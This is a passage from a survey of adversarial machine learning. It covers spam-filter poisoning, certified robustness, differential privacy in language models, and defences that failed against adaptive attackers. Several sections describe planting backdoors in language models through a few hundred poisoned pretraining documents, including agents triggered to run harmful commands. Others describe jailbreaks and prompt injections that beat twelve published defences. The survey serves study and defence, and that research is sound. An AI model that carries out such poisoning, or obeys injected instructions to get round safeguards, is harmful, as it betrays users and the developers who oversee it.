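If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a filter that is 99% accurate on honest mail can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, since 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. Disguised spam differs from honest legitimate mail only in its strong clue, so a filter that almost never blocks legitimate mail, even when that clue is misleading, must let most of the disguised spam through. More training data would not raise this limit.

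In 2020 Yang and colleagues found that in several standard image collections, the distance between images of different classes was more than twice the size of the alteration that attackers are usually allowed. When classes are this far apart, a classifier that had all the images, correctly labelled, could be perfect with or without an attack by giving each image the class of its nearest neighbour. The loss of accuracy that robust training causes in these collections must therefore come from the training methods or a shortage of data, not from the task itself. Spam and legitimate email are probably not separated this clearly, because the same newsletter can be spam to one person and welcome to another.

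A shortage of data is a plausible explanation for why learners fail to withstand small changes to their inputs. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) described a simple task with two bell-shaped classes that an ordinary learner can solve from a single example. If the learner has to withstand small changes to every feature, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. With a million features, it needs on the order of a thousand examples instead of one.

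These theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different distributions of data. The trade-off for a real task could be calculated if its distribution were known, but people mostly use machine learning when it isn't. So for an actual spam filter, nobody can yet say how much of the lost accuracy a better method might recover.

### From prediction games to certificates

Problem 5 is to find a training method with a proof that covers realistic attackers. The most developed attempt of the period used game theory. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) describe a game in which a learner chooses a model w and an adversary chooses a change a to the data. Each has its own loss to minimize, and the two losses need not be exact opposites. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (w, a) in which neither side can lower its own loss by changing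 only its own choice.

Such a pair may not exist if each side must commit to a single choice. In the earlier example, suppose filter P misses 2% of misspelled spam and 60% of padded spam, while filter Q misses 10% and 15%. If a padded message that gets through earns the spammer 80% as much as a misspelled one, padding earns more than misspelling against Q (0.8 × 15 = 12, compared with 10). The provider's best reply to padding is Q, so neither side wants to change. But if a padded message earns only half as much, spammers who face Q will switch to misspelling, the provider will switch to P, the spammers will go back to padding, and the provider will return to Q. The game that Dalvi and colleagues ran in 2004 cycled in much the same way.

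Brückner and Scheffer looked for conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists, so that the two sides can't end up choosing strategies from different equilibria. Their main theorem had a flaw, and a corrected version followed three years later. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, used the theory to derive two learning algorithms, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine, and studied them on e-mail spam. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg games for adversarial prediction problems*, had already studied games in which one side moves first and the other replies, as when a spammer can test messages against a filter already in use.

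These theorems guarantee that a stable outcome exists and that an algorithm can find it. They don't bound the harm if the defender has misjudged the attacker's cost function. A hospital defending itself against someone who simply wants to cause damage should not accept that risk, though a mail provider might reasonably do so.

Later work on provable guarantees mostly dropped the attacker's motives and limited only how much the attacker can change. The best-known method for large neural networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, from it. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability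 at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With two classes the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the proof, an attacker moves the input by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. For a given p_A, the classifier most vulnerable to this has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. That boundary starts σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre of the cloud, so the answer cannot change, for this or any other classifier with the same p_A, until d exceeds that distance.

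With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values that the attacker can change, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all of them, a distance of 1.16 allows a change of about 0.003 in each, less than one step between the 256 brightness levels that a screen can show. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 43, so this certificate offers no protection against it.

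The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. This is still far below the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on unaltered photographs.

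Gaussian noise can't meaningfully be added to words, so text needs other methods. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues proposed a check for harmful requests to language models, after attackers found that appending a string of odd characters to a request could make a model comply. The check deletes the last token (a word or piece of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a filter on every version. If the attacker has added no more tokens than the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the check catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original.

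The proof takes one line and works for any filter. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the check runs the filter 21 times. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly. There are more than 166,000 ways to delete up to three tokens from a prompt of 100. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to block a harmless request by mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover the obvious attacks of rewording the request, translating it or spreading it over several messages.

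CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits what an attacker can do without making the model itself robust. It is for assistants that read e-mail and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. One language model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and ordinary software enforces rules on where outside data may go. If the rules forbid forwarding the user's files, a planted instruction to forward them fails even if it changes the output of the model that reads it. The guarantee covers only the assistant's actions, so planted text could still make a summary false. The guarantee also depends on someone writing the right rules.

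Theory has therefore solved problem 5 for attackers restricted to measurable changes, such as small changes in brightness or a limited number of added tokens. Huang and colleagues complained in 2011 that nobody had proposed a proven defence against evasion, but such defences now exist. However, real attackers can make larger changes as long as the attack still works.

### Privacy

For problem 8 the period already had a definition, differential privacy. Users of large models generally rely on a slightly weaker form, which adds a small allowance δ to the earlier inequality. For databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

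Pr(M(D₁) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₂) in S) + δ

In 2011 the open question was how to build useful learners that satisfy differential privacy. The usual answer is a training method that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which combines corrections computed from a batch of examples. The method caps the size of each example's correction, so that no example can have a large influence, and then adds random noise to the total.

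In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues used this method to train a billion-parameter language model from scratch at Google. According to *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), the model was the first private one of that size. It still appears to be the largest private model with published weights.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If δ is ignored, someone who thinks there is an even chance that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure of it by studying the model, since e² is about 7.4. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the complete model, unlimited computing power and any other information.

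The batches had to be very large, and Sinha and colleagues used about 518,000 sequences in each step. If each correction has a maximum length of 1, the corrections can add up to at most 518,000, while the noise across a billion parameters has a length of about 19,000. With a batch of 5,000, the same noise would drown out the corrections. Google Research's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma*, acknowledged that the method also makes training less stable and more expensive.

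The loss of quality is large. The table shows scores on three standard tests, the first two on reasoning and common sense and the last on factual knowledge.

| Model | Private | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | yes | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | no | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | no | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compared the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. GPT-2, from 2019, still beats the model on HellaSwag.

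Given the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50, while the ordinary Gemma models sometimes did. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

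The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record, so repetition doesn't break it. But the standard bound for k copies multiplies ε by k. With ε = 2, five copies raise the factor from e² to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives no meaningful protection. Google's sampling could put a document into the training mixture up to seven times. The guarantee therefore protects a person whose address appears on one web page if that page was used once, but not a person whose address appears on twenty pages.

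Privacy may not account for the whole difference between the models, because VaultGemma is smaller than the Gemma 2 model and had different training data from the Llama model. Diwan and colleagues also don't know how often each passage occurred in Google's data. In another test, they found real people's details in two of 200 answers to simple prompts, but they cautioned that this doesn't prove memorisation.

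The same arithmetic explains why differentially private training gives only slight protection against poisoning. The guarantee treats a poisoned example like any other record, so at ε = 2 one such example can make a bad outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. With ten poisoned examples, the limit on that factor rises to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is too large to rule anything out.

Private training also seems to harm models in ways that the benchmarks don't fully capture. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a six-billion-parameter model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on topics that were new to it. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure before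 this training was 32.9%, so the model learned nothing measurable about these topics at the stricter setting. The difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 was significant on science topics but not clearly so on AI topics. Human judges also found more errors in the private model's output.

Ramesh and colleagues found that when a private model hadn't learned a fact, it made something up instead of leaving the fact out. The privacy noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to occur several times before a private model learned it. Repetition weakens the privacy guarantee, so a private model gives the least protection to the facts it learns best. This is acceptable if the repeated facts are public knowledge and the rare ones are private, but not for a hospital that mentions one patient in dozens of records,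 where the repeated facts are private.

Another objection is that the method defends against the wrong attacker. Its noise protects against someone who holds the model's weights, but *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that most users of a commercial model see only its answers. A company that never releases its weights may be giving up accuracy to stop an attack that its users can't carry out. It could add noise to the answers instead, but then it would have to count the privacy loss from every answer. When the weights themselves carry the privacy guarantee, users can ask any number of questions without weakening it.

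## What experiments with simulated attacks have shown

Few learning systems in use have security guarantees strong enough to rely on, so researchers usually judge their security by attacking them and measuring the damage. Such experiments can prove that a system is weak but not, as Kloft and Laskov pointed out, that it is secure.

### Poisoning a spam filter

The Berkeley group mainly attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Like naive Bayes, it scores each word in a message, but it combines the scores with a statistical test and can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues tested it on mailboxes drawn from a public collection of 92,189 messages.

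The simulated attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off and see all the spam. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not choose its label, so every attack message entered the training data as spam. This limit is realistic because it is hard to trick people into marking junk as legitimate.

In the "dictionary attack", each attack message contained a very long list of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam. The main experiment used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and raised the attacker's share to as much as 10%. A smaller one, with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages and a share of 1%, shows what happened to legitimate mail:

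| Words in the attack messages | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (impractical) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

About ten messages were enough to ruin the filter. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in e-mail.

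Huang and colleagues explained why so few attack messages were needed. Common words appear in so much legitimate mail that a few attack messages barely change their scores. But most words are rare, and the filter has seen too little legitimate mail containing them to offset the attack. Although any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, that message will probably contain several rare words.

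In the "focused attack", the attacker tried to block one particular legitimate message, such as a competitor's offer to a customer, by guessing some of the words it would contain and putting them in the attack messages. In the main experiment, with 5,000 training messages and 200 targets, an attacker who guessed half the words did about as much damage to the target as the Usenet list did to mail in general.

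Barreno and colleagues also tried a defence, the one that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that does too much harm. It rejected every dictionary message. The table shows how it did against focused attacks, again with a 1% share:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets labelled legitimate, no defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
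| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The defence checks for harm to a sample of known messages, but a focused attack harms only one future message, which may not resemble any of them. Even when the attacker guessed every word, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

With no attack, the defence lowered the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. It also made training about 100 times slower. Barreno and colleagues warned that it might reject genuine examples of a new kind of spam because they looked so different from earlier spam. They tested it only against the original attacks. An adaptive attacker might spread the dictionary over many messages, each doing too little harm for the defence to detect, so the perfect score against dictionary attacks is weak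 evidence about problem 6.

### What the attacker's knowledge is worth

The Berkeley group's other large experiment tested a detector for a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. The detector measured the volume of traffic on each of 54 links and learned the main patterns in how those volumes rose and fell together. A surge that didn't fit the patterns raised an alarm. The attacker planned to flood one route through the network, and prepared by adding junk traffic to that route while the detector was training. The detector then learned to treat large swings there as normal.

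Huang and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An uninformed attacker added junk traffic at random, while a locally informed one could see the traffic on the link where the junk entered the network. A globally informed attacker could see every link and also knew all future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but this case gives a rough upper limit on how much knowledge could help an attacker.

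For each attacker, the researchers plotted the share of floods that the detector missed against the amount of junk traffic. The vertical distance between two curves shows how much more often the better-informed attacker succeeded with the same amount of junk. The horizontal distance shows how much less junk that attacker needed for the same success rate. If the curves for the locally and globally informed attackers were close together, the network's owner would gain little by hiding data about the other links.

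A locally informed attacker who raised the average traffic on the links by 10% increased the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. A sudden rise that large might attract attention on a backbone network, so Huang and colleagues also tested gradual poisoning. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic after removing anything it had flagged, while the attacker began with a little junk traffic and increased it each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. The slower rates took many weeks but were harder to notice. At 1% a week, the junk grows by only about a fifth in twenty weeks, compared with quadrupling in ten weeks at 15%.

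Removing flagged traffic before retraining didn't protect the detector, because each week's poisoned model was used to flag the next week's data. Barreno and colleagues had warned about this kind of gradual attack in 2006, and in this experiment it worked on a model of a real network.

These experiments made problem 3 measurable, but their results are hard to combine because they defined the attacker's knowledge differently. In the spam experiment, it was the share of a message's words that the attacker could guess, and in the network experiment it was which links the attacker could see. Neither result shows the owner of a different system which of its secrets are worth protecting.

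### One bad training example

In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked the support vector machine, a learner more sophisticated than SpamBayes and very popular at the time. It separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Only some of the training examples determine where the boundary lies, mostly those close to it or on the wrong side, so one badly placed example can move it a long way.

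The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* starts with a mislabelled training example. A program then changes the example in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors on a separate set of data. Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they showed in detail, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image that the program had not adjusted did less damage.

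The poisoned image made up about 1% of the training data, as the attack messages did in the smaller SpamBayes experiments, but this attacker had two advantages that the spammer lacked. First, the attacker knew the training data. Biggio and colleagues called this generally unrealistic, but defended it as a worst case and pointed out that an attacker could collect similar data instead. Second, the attacker could choose the poisoned image's label, which they admitted was an important practical limitation, since an attacker can't choose labels when trusted people label the data. The results also varied a lot between runs, partly because the training sets were small.

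This method was new because a program could find the damaging example by itself. The dictionary attack depended on someone understanding how SpamBayes treats rare words, but the new method needed only a way to calculate how changing one example affects the errors.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish, but an attacker would find it very hard to supply 1% of a model's training data. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is more than a million long documents. If poisoning requires a fixed share of the data, larger models, which train on more data, should be safer.

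*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that one kind of attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text a model was trained on. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount to check whether the quantity of clean text made a difference.

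The documents taught the model a backdoor, which is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Here the response was gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 with the trigger.

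The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was about equally effective even though these shares differ by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data there from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

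This matters for problem 1 because many theoretical bounds depend on the attacker's share of the data, which falls as honest data are added. But adding honest text doesn't seem to weaken a backdoor much, probably because that text never contains the trigger and so gives the model no evidence against the hidden rule. SpamBayes had a similar weakness with rare words.

The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, and tested both on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

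Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 2, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues proved that a should generally be 2 if the training objective depends smoothly on ε, but the values they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. They suggest this happens because language contains many rare but informative examples. They showed that such examples can produce this kind of law in a simplified model, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for real language models.

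An operator estimating how much harm poisoning can do therefore has to specify the kind of harm. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set should barely affect a model's average performance, but they may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The 2025 study used only simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether those planted in the original training data would survive the further training that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

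Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both points. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run a harmful command. The table shows how often it did so at least once in 32 attempts:

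| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data, and in the range of model sizes tested, it was stronger in larger models. Ordinary testing would not have revealed it, because without the trigger the agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

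But a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 for the largest model, using the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test only once, but it used ten times as many documents as the 2025 study needed. A few hundred documents may be enough to teach a model to produce gibberish but not to teach it an action that has to survive several more stages of training.

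*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of size. The experiment used comments in public discussions to make models prefer one name over another. In a model with 65 million parameters and 0.1% poison, the favoured name's score rose from 55.3% to 73.9%, and about 40% of the effect remained after further training on following instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained.

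The two results may be compatible. Graf and colleagues' poison changed a general preference, which can affect ordinary answers, so training on ordinary answers could correct it. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and clean training data rarely or never contain the trigger. If this is right, further training on clean data is a better defence against propaganda than against backdoors. Nobody has yet tested either effect in models as large as the biggest commercial ones.

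### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Problem 6 is to build defences that still work after capable attackers have studied them. The longest experimental record is for image classifiers and dates from 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify a picture.

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to attract wide attention. It trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, which makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The following year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded against distilled networks every time.

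Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors and presented the results at AISec in 2017. In 2018, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied mainly on hiding the information that attack programs use to decide which way to change an image. Better search methods still found the errors, and six of the seven defences failed completely and the other in part.

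By then researchers knew they should test defences against adaptive attackers, and many tried, but it didn't help much. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although the papers proposing them had generally included some kind of adaptive test. People who have spent months building a defence may not be the best ones to break it, and they have little reason to keep trying once their own attacks fail.

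One approach lasted. In adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed into a strong defence for neural networks in a paper published in 2018, the learner solves

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + δ), y)

Here f_w is the network with weights w, x is an image, y is its label, and δ is a change to the image that alters each brightness value by at most ε. At each step, a program searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the network trains on the changed images. The program searches again as the network improves, so the network can't succeed by memorising old attacks. Dekel and colleagues had trained filters against the worst possible deletion of features in much the same way.

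Adversarial training has survived many attempts to break it, but it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes in brightness may still fail when someone rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object. It also misclassifies some unaltered images that an ordinary network would classify correctly.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models have brought two new versions of the problem. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else. Developers have proposed many defences and often reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

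Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of these defences with attacks designed to defeat them. They used automated search and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. None of the defences held up:

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
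| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One defence that used training let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard test, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. The defence had learned to resist a fixed list of attacks, as Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had in 2005.

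On a selected set of cases, automated search for attacks on language models succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks is therefore likely to overestimate its security. Image classifiers are different, because simple programs find damaging changes much more reliably than people can.

The study also measured how much secrecy helps a defence, which Barreno and colleagues had wanted to do in 2006. One defence compared the model's behaviour in two runs and relied on the attacker not knowing what happened in the second. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. The secret therefore helped a little, but far less than a cryptographic key would have.

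Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes let them see a detector's confidence scores. A critic could reasonably object that many real attackers have neither. Nasr and colleagues replied that they were testing whether the defences could be broken, and that a defence that fails after a day's work on rented computers isn't secure. That is the right standard for problem 6. But a company deciding whether to install a detector also cares about careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agreed that detectors are useful for blocking some of them.

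Their sample did not include designs like CaMeL, which restrict what an assistant can do even if an injected instruction fools the model. The failures are evidence against trying to make a model recognise or ignore every attack, but much weaker evidence against trying to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Signs of improvement

Breaking some defences now takes much more work than it used to. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of "constitutional classifiers", separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. Of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within about a week, four participants had completed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them had found a universal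 jailbreak, a single approach that works for nearly any forbidden question.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a newer version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, which matters because a filter can easily stop attacks by refusing too many harmless requests.

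These are a developer's figures about its own product, and they cover a narrow range of subjects. The testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, though someone might find one in 17,000. But the testers were trying to defeat this particular system, so the result is much better evidence than a low score on a fixed list of old attacks. It supports the claim that a defence can make attacks take enough time and resources to discourage many people, which is a more modest claim than problem 6 requires.

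### Security evaluation curves

Problem 7 is to agree on a definition of security and find a test that predicts how systems perform under real attack. The most useful testing tool researchers have developed is the security evaluation curve, which plots a system's performance against the strength of an attack. The SpamBayes and network experiments both produced such curves, as did Biggio and colleagues' experiment with increasing numbers of poisoned digits.

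A curve of performance against attack strength is more informative than a single score because the system that does better at one strength may do worse at another, as with Lowd and Meek's two spam filters. But the curve also depends on which attack is simulated. A cleverer attack could do more damage at the same strength, so performance under the best possible attack can only be the same as the curve shows or worse.

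Developers now also measure the strength of an attack by the number of attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* reported a prompt injection test run by the security company Gray Swan. About 5% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, about 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.953^100, or more than 99%. The measured rate is much lower, so some test cases must have been far harder to attack than others. Developers could use this result by studying what made those cases harder. But attackers can choose the easier cases, and an assistant that reads thousands of web pages a day gives them many chances, so the 5% that a simpler test would have measured is a poor guide to the risk.

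### Shared benchmarks

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, compares defences for image classifiers. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and allows the attacker to change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack programs that adjust themselves to the network. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, RobustBench can lower that entry's score.

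An ordinary network gets almost every picture wrong under this test. Madry and colleagues' network got about 44% right. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues' network got about 74% right, and 94% on unaltered pictures. Amini and colleagues then modified that network and reached about 75%. This is real progress against attackers with full access to the network, but the best networks still make about four times as many errors under attack as on unaltered pictures.

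Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy would level off at around 90%, even with far more computing power. They also showed people the altered pictures and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the changes made a picture look like something else. In those cases, the network may be right to disagree with the official answer.

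RobustBench gives the field a shared definition of success and a score that designers can't easily inflate, which is more than anyone had in 2012. But it achieves this by limiting its scope. The main ranking covers only small changes to pictures, not poisoning or stickers, and it excludes some types of defence, such as those that rely on randomness, because its standard attacks can't test them reliably. It also assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the network, so a network that scores badly might still be adequate where an attacker knows little and gets only one try.

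Language models have no equivalent. AgentDojo, a shared test for assistants that use tools, includes a standard collection of prompt injections, and several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done very well on it. Nasr and colleagues had to use different tests for different defences, and warned that the numbers are not comparable.

Grading is another difficulty. A program can easily check whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but someone has to decide whether a long answer is harmful. Developers often leave this to another language model, which can make mistakes and which an attack can also fool. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, which would be hard to do for a benchmark that tests every new model.

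## What deployed systems and their operators show

In the 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, two network security researchers in Berkeley, pointed out that researchers had published many intrusion detectors based on machine learning but hardly anyone used them. Most networks still relied on signatures of known attacks. Machine learning worked for spam filtering and book recommendations, so Sommer and Paxson tried to explain why it had failed in intrusion detection.

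Sommer and Paxson's main explanation was that learning programs are better at recognising what they have seen before than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has only normal traffic to learn from. The detector works only if its training data cover nearly all normal traffic, and real traffic varies too much for that. Mistakes also do more harm than in a book recommender, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Even a correct alarm shows only that some traffic is unusual, and someone still has to work out whether it is dangerous, a problem they called the semantic gap. Companies also rarely share their traffic, so researchers had little realistic data to test on.

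They ranked evasion low on their list. They agreed that an attacker could learn to evade a detector, but most attackers at the time went after easy targets and had little reason to study one victim's defences.

Their claim about deployment is now out of date. SANS, a security training institute, surveyed 536 security and IT staff, and 78% said they were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). The figure overstates use across the industry because every respondent worked for an organisation that was using AI or planning to. The survey also counted asking ChatGPT to explain a log file as using AI, and only 27% of those using AI called their deployment mature. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and several security vendors.

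Sommer and Paxson's reasons have held up better. When asked where they trusted AI to decide without a person, 49% of respondents chose sorting threats into known types and only 29% chose detecting abnormal behaviour. 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, with false alarms and trouble recognising new threats among the main complaints. These are opinions, not measurements of accuracy, but they fit the 2010 argument closely. Yet when Bromiley asked what worked best against attackers who use AI, behavioural detection came first, with 48%. Respondents seem to want anomaly detectors, but with a person checking the results.

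### Good results on stored data

Sommer and Paxson's complaint about testing also held for the decade that followed. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped settle disputes, and they gave each paper the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90%, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73%, the learner benefited from information it would not have in use, such as data from the future. More than half tested only in the laboratory, and more than half at least partly neglected attacks on the learner itself.

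Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers as representative examples, so the percentages are rough. But when they wrote to the papers' authors, 92% of the 49 who replied agreed that laboratory-only testing was common in the field.

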